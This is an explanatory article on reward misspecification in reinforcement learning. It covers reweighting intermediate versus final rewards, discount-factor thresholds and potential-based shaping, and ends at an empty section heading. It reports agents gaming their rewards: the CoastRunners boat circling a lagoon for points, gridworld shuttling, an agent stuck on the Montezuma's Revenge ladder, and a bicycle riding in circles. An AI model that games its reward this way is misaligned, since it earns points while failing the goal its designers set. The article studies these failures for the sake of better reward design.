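# Reweighting Intermediate and Final Rewards to Correct a Misspecified Reward, and Its Limits

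## Intermediate and final rewards, and the boat-race example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A designer writes the rule that computes the reward, and a mistake in that rule may show only after training, when the program collects points without finishing the task. Designers often respond by reweighting the reward, which means keeping the rule but giving fewer points for intermediate steps and more for completion. Whether this works depends on more than the numbers chosen, and values that fix the problem in one task can fail in a longer version of the same task.

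### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the world it acts in, which consists of the states, the actions available in each state, and the rules by which actions change states. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the usual formal version in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action, then receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given as the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks break into episodes that each start afresh, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze.

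Training aims at the largest return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward of 1,000 points is worth about 370 points to an agent 100 steps away and between 6 and 7 points to an agent 500 steps away. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

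These definitions don't include the designer's final objective, such as finishing a race, which affects training only through the reward. A mismatch between the reward and that objective is called reward misspecification, and an agent is reward hacking when it earns high reward through behaviour that fails to achieve the objective.

Even a small mismatch can matter. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot isn't getting better at escaping. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of exactly 1, so the robot can't increase its return by escaping sooner. The same chapter mentions the more usual choice for mazes, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. Each extra step then lowers the return, so the optimal policy is to take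 the shortest way out.

### Why designers pay for steps along the way

A final reward is for completing the task, and an intermediate reward is for anything earlier, such as a pickup, a subgoal or apparent progress. If the environment gives a reward only at the end, the reward is sparse. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines a sparse reward as one where the agent receives a signal only after a long sequence of specific actions. With a dense reward, the agent receives a signal after almost every action.

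Sparse rewards are attractive because the designer can often state them correctly. But a new agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the reward, every episode returns zero and all policies look equally good. If a task requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four options for each move, a random agent will complete it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so it may well never receive a reward even if the reward function is correct.

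So designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Booth, Knox and colleagues (AAAI 2023) write that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, so experts usually replace it with a dense one, which they find by ad hoc trial and error.

An intuitive replacement is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, 2019) points out that simple rewards of this kind often fail because learning settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. In a maze, for example, a dead end right beside the exit can score better than the first half of the correct route. More generally, the paper argues that successful reward shaping takes careful engineering and is specific to the problem, which is one reason to doubt that reward values that work well on one problem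 will work on another.

### The boat that did not finish

The best-known case of an agent collecting points along the way comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's December 2016 blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Most people would take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and progress round the course earns nothing directly. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Using a game's own score as the reward was standard at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

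The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The post also reports that circling in the lagoon earned a higher score than completing the course in the normal way could. This matters more for the repair than the agent's 20 percent lead over humans, which might only mean that it steered well. If circling scores higher than finishing, then it was the better policy by the only measure that training used, and more training would not have sent the boat to the finish.

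Accounts differ on where the points came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the case as badly designed shaping, in which a shaping reward for hitting blocks changed the optimal policy. It adds that potential-based shaping avoids this. In OpenAI's own account, the points are the game's score, and there is no separate reward for finishing. A designer who has added points to a finishing reward can shrink them and rely on the finishing reward, but shrinking the points in CoastRunners would have left no other reward to rely on.

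### The obvious repair

The natural response is to pay fewer points per target and add a large bonus for finishing. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text on value alignment, puts direct reward for race completion to students as a discussion question. Leaving discounting aside, one can write the return as

$$w_T \times (\text{targets hit}) + w_F \times (1 \text{ if the boat finishes, otherwise } 0).$$

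Reweighting changes the weights $w_T$ and $w_F$ but not what the rule measures and rewards. In CoastRunners, as Clark and Amodei describe it, $w_F$ was zero, so adding a bonus for finishing counts as reweighting only if one treats finishing as already part of the rule, with a weight of zero. That seems fair for a racing game, which presumably registers a finish anyway. Penalising the boat for driving the wrong way would not be reweighting, because it adds a new measurement.

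Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, because doubling both doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Lowering the reward for targets, the first half of the repair, therefore doesn't change the best policy by itself. While $w_F$ is zero, staying in the lagoon is best whether each target is worth ten points or one.

A much smaller boat race shows the same thing with numbers that can be checked by hand. Jan Leike and colleagues included it in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of grid-based test environments, each with a reward function and a separate function that measures performance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses it to test agents built on language models. A square track with four arrow tiles runs clockwise round a wall. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*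 (2026), the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore step on and off a single tile, collecting 3 points each time it enters, without ever going round the track.

If the track is eight cells around a central wall, with an arrow on every second cell, a lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, for a total of 12 − 8 = 4 points. Moving on and off one arrow tile for eight steps also enters an arrow four times, so it earns the same 4 points. The two policies would still tie if the designer changed the reward for each arrow from 3 to 5 or 50, because both collect arrows at the same rate. Any positive bonus for each completed lap would break the tie. CoastRunners would have needed a larger bonus, because circling in the lagoon already scored more than finishing the race.

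Breaking a tie in theory does not guarantee that an agent will learn the lap, but some evidence suggests that it can on this small track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports that an agent trained on the arrow reward discovers the exploit by itself. Ten agents trained on the environment's true return, which stays at zero for an agent that shuttles, were well behaved. That experiment replaced the reward, so it did not test reweighting, but it does show that agents could learn the task once shuttling was no longer rewarded.

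For CoastRunners itself there is no such evidence. OpenAI's post does not report trying the repair. It describes no run with different point values, and it gives neither the points per target nor the length of an episode, so a reader cannot work out how large the bonus would have needed to be. Apart from care in designing reward functions, Clark and Amodei looked to other methods:

- With demonstrations, the agent would imitate how people complete the task. Since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course, so would the agent.
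- With human feedback, people would judge the quality of episodes or share control with the agent. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.
- With transfer learning, the agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one, which might put finishing first because racing games typically do.

They acknowledged that these methods might have shortcomings. For example, an agent that has learned from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty might assume the same in a setting where the harm is much greater. The weight is again wrong, but here the agent inferred it from other games instead of a designer choosing it.

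### What to achieve, and how

A stricter repair would remove the reward for hitting targets altogether. This is roughly what Sutton and Barto advise. They write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." For example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. The targets in CoastRunners play the same role as the pieces in this example. On this view, designers should build any useful knowledge of how to do the task into the agent's starting policy, or into its starting estimates of how much return each state leads to.

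Sutton and Barto are right about the danger, but following their advice strictly makes the reward sparse again. A boat that earns points only at the finishing line has to get there by accident at least once before it can learn anything. Their own examples are also less strict than the rule. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, they suggest +1 for each success and a small negative reward for jerkiness at every step, to encourage smooth movement. The penalty has to be small because, with a large enough one, the arm does best by keeping still.

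Reweighting is a compromise between the strict rule and the dense reward. The designer keeps the intermediate rewards large enough for the agent to learn from, but tries to make them too small to be worth collecting for their own sake. Whether any weighting can do both depends on the task.

*AI Finds A Way* raises the question of whether the boat would have learned to circle at all if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had had no lagoon, and concludes that a reward function has to be judged together with its environment. The same must hold after the reward function is repaired. A finishing bonus that outweighs the reward available in one lagoon may be too small if another lagoon offers more, and on a longer course discounting makes the bonus count for less while the boat is still far from the finish.

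The training algorithm matters as well. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss, so a set of weights can look sound only because the agent was not good enough to exploit its flaw. They also describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Changing the weight on that height would not have helped, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure. These examples leave open when changing the weights is enough, and how well the fix holds when the track, the algorithm or the environment changes.

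## Theory: how large the finishing reward must be

Suppose a boat is next to a lagoon where it can earn $p$ points every $L$ steps indefinitely. The finish line is $d$ steps away, and crossing it earns $F$ points and ends the episode. This simplified version of CoastRunners leaves out any targets on the way to the finish, which would make finishing somewhat more attractive. How large must $F$ be for finishing to be the optimal policy?

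### The loop against the finish

If the boat circles for ever, it earns its first $p$ points after $L$ steps, the next $p$ after $2L$ steps, and so on. With discounting, these add up to

$$p\gamma^L + p\gamma^{2L} + p\gamma^{3L} + \cdots = \frac{p\gamma^L}{1-\gamma^L}.$$

Heading straight for the finish is worth $\gamma^d F$. (Under the definition of the return given earlier, both amounts have one factor of $\gamma$ fewer, which doesn't affect the comparison.) So finishing is better when

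$$\gamma^d F > \frac{p\gamma^L}{1-\gamma^L}.$$

The same condition follows from comparing finishing now with doing one more circuit and then finishing. The extra circuit adds $p\gamma^L$ but delays the bonus by $L$ steps, which reduces its present value by a fraction $1-\gamma^L$. Finishing now is better if the loss is larger than the gain, and rearranging gives the inequality above. After the extra circuit, the boat is back where it started and faces the same choice. So if one more circuit is worthwhile, the next one is too, and the boat never finishes.

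With $p = 1$ and $L = 10$, the bonus must exceed roughly these values:

| Steps to the finish | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 110 |
| 300 | 193 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 219,000 | 270 |

Suppose a designer picks $F = 50$ and tests it on the 100-step track with $\gamma = 0.99$. The optimal policy is to finish, because the bonus is nearly twice the minimum needed. On the 300-step track, the same bonus is only about a quarter of the minimum, so the optimal policy is to circle forever. The bonus is also too small on the 100-step track with $\gamma = 0.999$.

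The required bonus grows exponentially with distance, doubling about every 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. Long distances occur in practice. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) studies tasks that last up to 2,000 steps.

### Why a higher discount factor may not help

Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 means that discounting shrinks the distant bonus less, but it also makes the loop more valuable. In the example, circling forever is worth about 9.5 points at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 99 points at $\gamma = 0.999$. The loop's value grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so with no discounting and no time limit, no finite bonus is enough.

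A given bonus therefore works only for a range of discount factors. With $F = 50$ and $d = 100$, finishing is optimal when $\gamma$ is between about 0.973 and 0.997. Below that range the bonus is discounted too heavily, and above it the loop is worth too much. On the 300-step track, $F = 50$ doesn't work for any $\gamma$, because the required bonus is always at least about 80.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an even smaller example of the same pattern. An agent chooses between 10 points immediately and a branch that gives 0, then 50, then −50. The branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is more than 10 only if $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The best choice therefore changes twice as $\gamma$ rises, even though the rewards stay the same.

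Things are different when every step has a cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) uses a line of six cells to show that a policy can be optimal under discounting and still miss a goal it could have reached. The paper mentions choosing a discount factor as close to 1 as possible as one possible precaution. That makes sense for costs, because the total cost of never arriving grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. But the boat earns reward by never arriving, so the same precaution makes its problem worse.

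Designers also have other reasons for choosing $\gamma$. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* trained PPO with discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. The lower discount factors gave better final performance on all three tasks, even when measured by the undiscounted return, which was the true objective. An engineer might reasonably lower $\gamma$ to make training more stable without realising that this also changes how large the finishing bonus has to be.

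### What the boat gives up by finishing

Finishing ends the episode and any chance of earning more points, so part of the bonus has to make up for that loss. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studies this problem in agents whose rewards came from people pressing keys for +1 or −1. It calls loops with a positive total reward "positive circuits". In one experiment, 86.6 percent of trainers created positive circuits while teaching an agent to cross a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The agents did best with low discount factors, and their performance fell sharply as $\gamma$ rose towards 1.

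Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, and later rewards still counted. Performance was generally high for all the discount factors below 1 that they tested and no longer depended much on which one they used.

The same change helps the boat. Suppose that crossing the line earns $F$ and puts the boat back at a point $d$ steps from the finish, with no end to the run. The value $V$ of always heading for the finish then satisfies $V = \gamma^d(F + V)$, and finishing is better than circling when

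$$F > \frac{p\gamma^{L-d}(1-\gamma^d)}{1-\gamma^L}.$$

For the 100-step track, this gives about 16 points at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10.5 at $\gamma = 0.999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the threshold approaches $pd/L$, which is 10. In that limit the agent just compares points per step, $F/d$ against $p/L$. A longer track still needs a larger bonus, but only in proportion to its length, so a 300-step track needs 30 points. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 therefore does help if finishing doesn't end the run.

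This changes the environment as the agent experiences it, and the weights can stay the same. It is also only a partial solution. Knox and Stone's good results came from an agent that updated its estimates for every state many times per move. When they restricted updates mostly to states near the agent's current position, as many practical algorithms do, positive rewards caused problems even in the continuing task.

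### A fixed time limit without discounting

Many games and training runs stop after a fixed number of steps. Returns are then finite even without discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ is possible. Suppose the limit is $T = 1{,}000$ steps, with $p = 1$, $L = 10$ and $d = 100$ as before. The boat has three obvious plans:

- Finishing immediately earns $F$.
- Circling until time runs out earns 100.
- Circling for 900 steps and then finishing on the last step earns $90 + F$.

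The last plan beats finishing immediately by 90 points, whatever the value of $F$. A bonus of more than 10 is enough to make the boat finish eventually, because circling for the last 100 steps would earn only 10 points. Raising the bonus from 11 to a million does not make the boat leave earlier.

This describes the optimal policy in a predictable environment. If random delays could make the boat miss the deadline, a larger bonus would be a reason to leave earlier, because missing the deadline would lose more reward. If $F$ is a million, the 90 extra points might be too small a difference to affect what a learning algorithm learns. Neither effect removes the incentive to delay.

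Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simplified version called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 point per step. The best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump. They also saw last-moment behaviour in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. An agent trained to cover as much distance as possible in the time allowed learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over.

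An agent needs to know how much time is left to do this. Pardo and colleagues show that without this information, the agent can't master the Last Moment problem and does best by staying put. A boat without a clock can't time its departure either, but it can still gain by delaying. Suppose that at each opportunity to leave, it takes another circuit with some small probability. This earns extra points on average, and the boat misses the finish only if it takes another circuit at all 91 opportunities to leave in time. For any finite $F$, a small enough probability makes the risk of missing the finish negligible compared with the gain.

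What does make the boat finish promptly is a cost for each step. If every step costs $c$ points until the episode ends, another circuit earns $p$ and costs $cL$. Circling loses points when

$$c > \frac{p}{L},$$

which is 0.1 in the example. Paying a bonus that shrinks by $c$ with every step has the same effect.

But a step cost also sets a new minimum for the bonus. At $c = 0.11$, the boat loses 11 points on the way to the finish. If it can end the episode early without a penalty, for instance by crashing, $F$ has to exceed 11 for finishing to score higher than crashing immediately. On the 300-step track, $F$ has to exceed 33. And unless the reward already includes time, adding a step cost goes beyond reweighting, because it adds a new term.

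The small gridworld boat race already has a step cost. Raising it above 1.5 points would make shuttling on and off an arrow lose points overall, but shuttling would still score the same as doing laps. A step cost favours finishing only if the agent stops incurring it after finishing.

Discounting also penalises delay, so with $\gamma < 1$ and a time limit, the boat finishes promptly if the bonus passes the original test. On the 100-step track with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus must exceed about 26 points to pass. If it is between about 16 and 26, the best plan is to circle for most of the episode and finish at the last moment.

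This assumes that the time limit is part of the task. Often the limit only resets the environment to give the agent more varied experience. For these cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm add an estimate of the rewards the agent would have earned after the cut-off. With this method, they trained a Hopper agent in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In the boat example, the algorithm would value the loop as if it never ended, so the original inequality would apply again. Two programmers using the same weights on the same track could therefore need different finishing bonuses because their code handles timeouts differently.

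### Pickups that can be taken only once

The endless loop depends on targets that reappear. If each pickup disappears for good, like the pellets in a level of Pac-Man, the agent can earn at most $Np$ points from $N$ pickups, however long it stays.

This makes it much easier to choose a bonus. With 20 pickups worth 1 point each and no discounting, any bonus above 20 makes every run that finishes score higher than every run that doesn't. This holds for any track length, as long as the boat can reach the finish within the time limit. A track with more pickups needs a larger bonus, but the designer can calculate it by counting the pickups.

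The boat may still take detours. Suppose collecting a pickup takes a ten-step detour that ends back on the route, and the point arrives on the last step of the detour. This is the same choice as whether to make one more circuit, so the earlier inequality applies. With $F = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour is worthwhile when the finish is more than about 166 steps away. The boat would collect pickups early in a long race and ignore similar ones near the finish.

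Unlike in the lagoon, the detours here run out. Twenty of them delay the boat by at most 200 steps, after which the only reward left is the one for finishing. Without discounting or a step penalty, delay doesn't reduce the boat's return, so the boat collects every reward it has time for before it finishes. If the designer wants a fast race, this is still a failure, but a much milder one.

The pickup rewards must actually be one-time. If an agent can earn the points again by putting an object down and picking it back up, it can keep repeating this loop.

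### When an intermediate goal becomes a trap

The intermediate rewards so far have come from targets that have little to do with finishing, but designers also often reward a step that the agent needs to take. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) call something that people want for its own sake a terminal goal, and a step towards it an instrumental goal. They analyse what happens when a reward function attributes some of the value of reaching the terminal goal to the instrumental goal itself.

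Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses to move, it gets to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there, or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward $M$. From there the agent goes back to the common state.

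The process never ends, and Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy is always to move. One cycle then takes $1/\varepsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$, which gives an average reward of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, this is about 1.1 points per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1.

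Now suppose a designer changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to some positive number $x$, to encourage the agent to go there. Staying at the instrumental goal earns $x$ on every step. Going round the cycle earns $x + M$ every $1/\varepsilon + 2$ steps. Staying is better when

$$x > \frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

This is a special case of Marklund and colleagues' Lemma 4, with rewards of 0 at the common state and $M$ at the terminal goal. For $M = 20$, an intermediate reward traps the agent if it is above 1.25 when $\varepsilon = 1/15$, or above about 0.13 when $\varepsilon = 1/150$, so a reward of 1 is safe in the first environment but traps the agent in the second. To avoid the trap with an intermediate reward of 1, the finishing reward $M$ must be more than 16 in the first environment and more than 151 in the second.

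Marklund and colleagues illustrate the trap with a seemingly small intermediate reward of $M/20$. By their lemma, this reward traps the agent only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19. It wouldn't trap the agent at $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the value in their diagram, though they say the illustration is for small $\varepsilon$.

The trap arises because the agent can collect the intermediate reward more often than the final one. At $\varepsilon = 1/15$, an agent following even the best policy is at the terminal goal on only one step in 17, but it could be at the instrumental goal on every step after reaching it. As $\varepsilon$ falls, the agent can be at the terminal goal less often, so a smaller intermediate reward is enough to outweigh the final reward.

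### Mixing reward with value

The main theorem covers one way of getting the reward wrong. Let $r$ be the true reward, and let $V_*(s)$ be the value of state $s$, meaning how much the optimal policy earns from then on, relative to its long-run average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal comes right after it. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, its reward is −1 and its value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's.

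Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, excluding 0. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. Ignoring $c$ and $k$, $\beta = 0.1$ means that the designer has mixed 90 percent of the true reward with 10 percent of the value.

The constants appear because scaling all the rewards up or down doesn't change the best policy, nor does adding the same number to each reward in a process that never ends. But in a race that ends at the finishing line, subtracting the same number from every step's reward penalizes taking longer, which can change the best policy from circling to finishing.

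Theorem 1 applies when the proxy always has at least some minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however small. For large enough $M$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, every policy that is optimal for the proxy then has a true average reward of −1, the worst possible. The proof shows that $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$ are sufficient. For 10 percent conflation, that means $\varepsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900.

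The trap can appear well outside those limits. By Lemma 4, when $M = 20$, the agent gets stuck if $\beta$ is above about 13 percent at $\varepsilon = 1/15$, or about 6 percent at $\varepsilon = 1/150$. With $M$ fixed at 20, the threshold can't fall below 5 percent, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The theorem therefore also requires a large $M$, because the mixed-in value has to be enough to cancel the penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal.

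Marklund and colleagues pick out two properties that make an environment sensitive to this kind of error:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

A finish line that ends the episode is an extreme case of the first property, since the agent can cross it only once. The second property makes it risky to reward necessary steps. The more useful a step is for reaching the goal, the more tempting it is to reward, but an agent that can repeat the step or remain there may never go further.

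Marklund and colleagues say that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The simple calculation with $x$ doesn't use that definition, but it is still specific to the three-state environment.

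The error can also arise when nobody sets the weights by hand. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Marklund and colleagues prove that comparing single transitions can lead the program to learn the value function instead of the reward if people consider future prospects but the program assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip. In the three-state example this is complete conflation, and at $\varepsilon = 1/15$ it traps the agent for any $M$ above about 1.08.

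### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a real game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. They describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Its learned reward function gave it points for being in a promising position. It could collect these repeatedly at the top of the ladder, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, they add that a video of the agent shows high proxy reward as it moves up the ladder.

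The agent comes from an experiment by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds to train a neural network to predict reward, and trained an agent on the network's predictions. In one test they froze the reward network from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the new agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its actual score collapsed.

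It's less clear that the agent got stuck for the reason Marklund and colleagues give. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe the comparisons behind the ladder example as human choices, which would fit the theory about people looking ahead. But in most of their experiments, apparently including those with frozen reward networks, Ibarz and colleagues used a program that compared clips by game score. They blame the loopholes on a network that matched the true reward less closely over short intervals, which let an agent exploit badly timed rewards. They also hid the ends of episodes, so for the agent the game was one continuous run. The ladder still illustrates a repeatable reward on the way to a goal, but it's weak evidence about how that reward arose.

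Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward network was frozen. If it kept learning from new comparisons during training, an annotator could mark the exploit as bad once the agent started using it. Marklund and colleagues are wary of relying on such fixes. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient repeating short exercises because it earns reward for each one. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck repeating another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

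The same experiments include a simpler case of a weight that was too small. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player has to surface from time to time. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and their agents never learned to surface. An agent that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies, and the extra points made up for the penalty. A larger penalty might have helped, but comparisons are a poor way to find the right size because, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

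## Theory: safe rewards for progress, and errors no weights repair

A reward for progress can create a loop just as reappearing targets can. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

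The bicycle spends about half of each circle getting closer to the goal, which earns points, and half getting further away, which carries no penalty. A smaller weight on progress reduces the net gain from each circle but never makes it negative. Whether the agent heads for the goal then depends on the final reward, the distance and the discount factor, as it did for the boat in the lagoon. Penalizing the agent for lost ground removes the net gain from circling at any weight.

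### Paying for the change in a score

Klassen gives a small example of the problem. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Moving from the last position into the goal earns 100 points, every other move loses 1 point, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move backwards still loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains a point every two moves. With no time limit, it can do this forever and collect more than any finite reward at the goal.

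The repair gives every position a score and rewards the agent for the change in that score. Klassen uses scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A move forwards earns 2 points as before, but a move backwards now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. The direct route from the first position earns 106 points instead of 97, and a route with one step back and forth earns 104 instead of 95. Both routes gain 9 points, so the direct route is still better by 2.

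Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell put this in general form in 1999. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see why this leaves the optimal policy alone, add up the extra rewards over $T$ steps, discounting each one:

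$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All the terms in between cancel. For example, the move into state $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the move out of it contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that if the process never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent has no control over where it starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best after the change.

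Multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential, so a designer who rewards progress through a potential can choose any weight without changing which policy is optimal. This holds for a track of any length and at any discount factor. Some language model developers take differences between successive rewards for reasoning steps in a similar way.

The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners can't take this form. After a lap of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the targets have reappeared, so its state has the same score as before and the lap should earn nothing extra.

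The difference also matters for necessary steps. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, with $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, any reward above 1.25 at the instrumental goal traps the agent. A bonus of 3 points for every step spent there raises the reward from −1 to 2, which is enough to trap it. If the designer uses the same 3 points as a potential, the agent receives them on arrival, gets nothing extra for staying, and loses them when it moves on, so they add nothing over a full cycle.

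### The converse, and what it means for hand-set weights

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Jenner and colleagues present it, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged under every set of transition rules and every original reward. So an added reward that no potential can produce will change the optimal policies for at least one combination of transition rules and original reward.

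Klassen's row of positions shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1.5 points for each move forwards, instead of 3, and adds no penalty for moves backwards. After the 1-point penalty for every move, a move forwards earns half a point and a move backwards loses 1. Going back and forth therefore loses half a point, so the best policy is to head for the goal, and the weight looks fine if we consider only this environment.

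If we add a slide that takes the agent from the fourth position to the first in one move, the agent loses 1 point by sliding down and earns 1.5 by climbing back up in three moves. It gains half a point on every circuit and never needs to reach the goal, even though the weight, step penalty and final reward are unchanged. If the progress reward were based on a potential, the slide would take away all the progress points the agent had earned on the climb.

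The general proof uses the same idea. If an added reward is not potential-based, two routes from the same state can earn different amounts of it. Suppose route A earns 5 more points of the added reward than route B, while the original reward gives B 3 more points than A. B is the better choice under the original reward, but the addition makes A better by 2 points. This requires only an environment in which the agent can choose between the two routes.

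For the converse, Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that the designer knows nothing about the transition rules, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more, for instance that an agent in a grid can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that even when the designer can rule out some transitions, (bounded) potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, as long as the remaining possibilities include environments where the agent can control which of the possible next states it reaches.

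When the designer knows the environment and the original reward completely, other additions can also be harmless, as 1.5 points per move was before the slide appeared. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Hand-set weights may therefore still work on the track where the designer tuned them, but the converse rules out a guarantee that they will also work elsewhere.

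Knox gives a similar pair of examples in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, set in a small grid where the agent's purpose is to reach a goal quickly. With 1 point for each action towards the goal and 0 for any other, the agent does best by approaching the goal as many times as possible, so it has no reason to arrive. With 0 points for each action towards the goal and −1 for any other, it does best by going straight there. But this second reward is only as good as the designer's knowledge of the route, and Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal or if the designer was wrong about which actions lead to it.

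### The end of the episode

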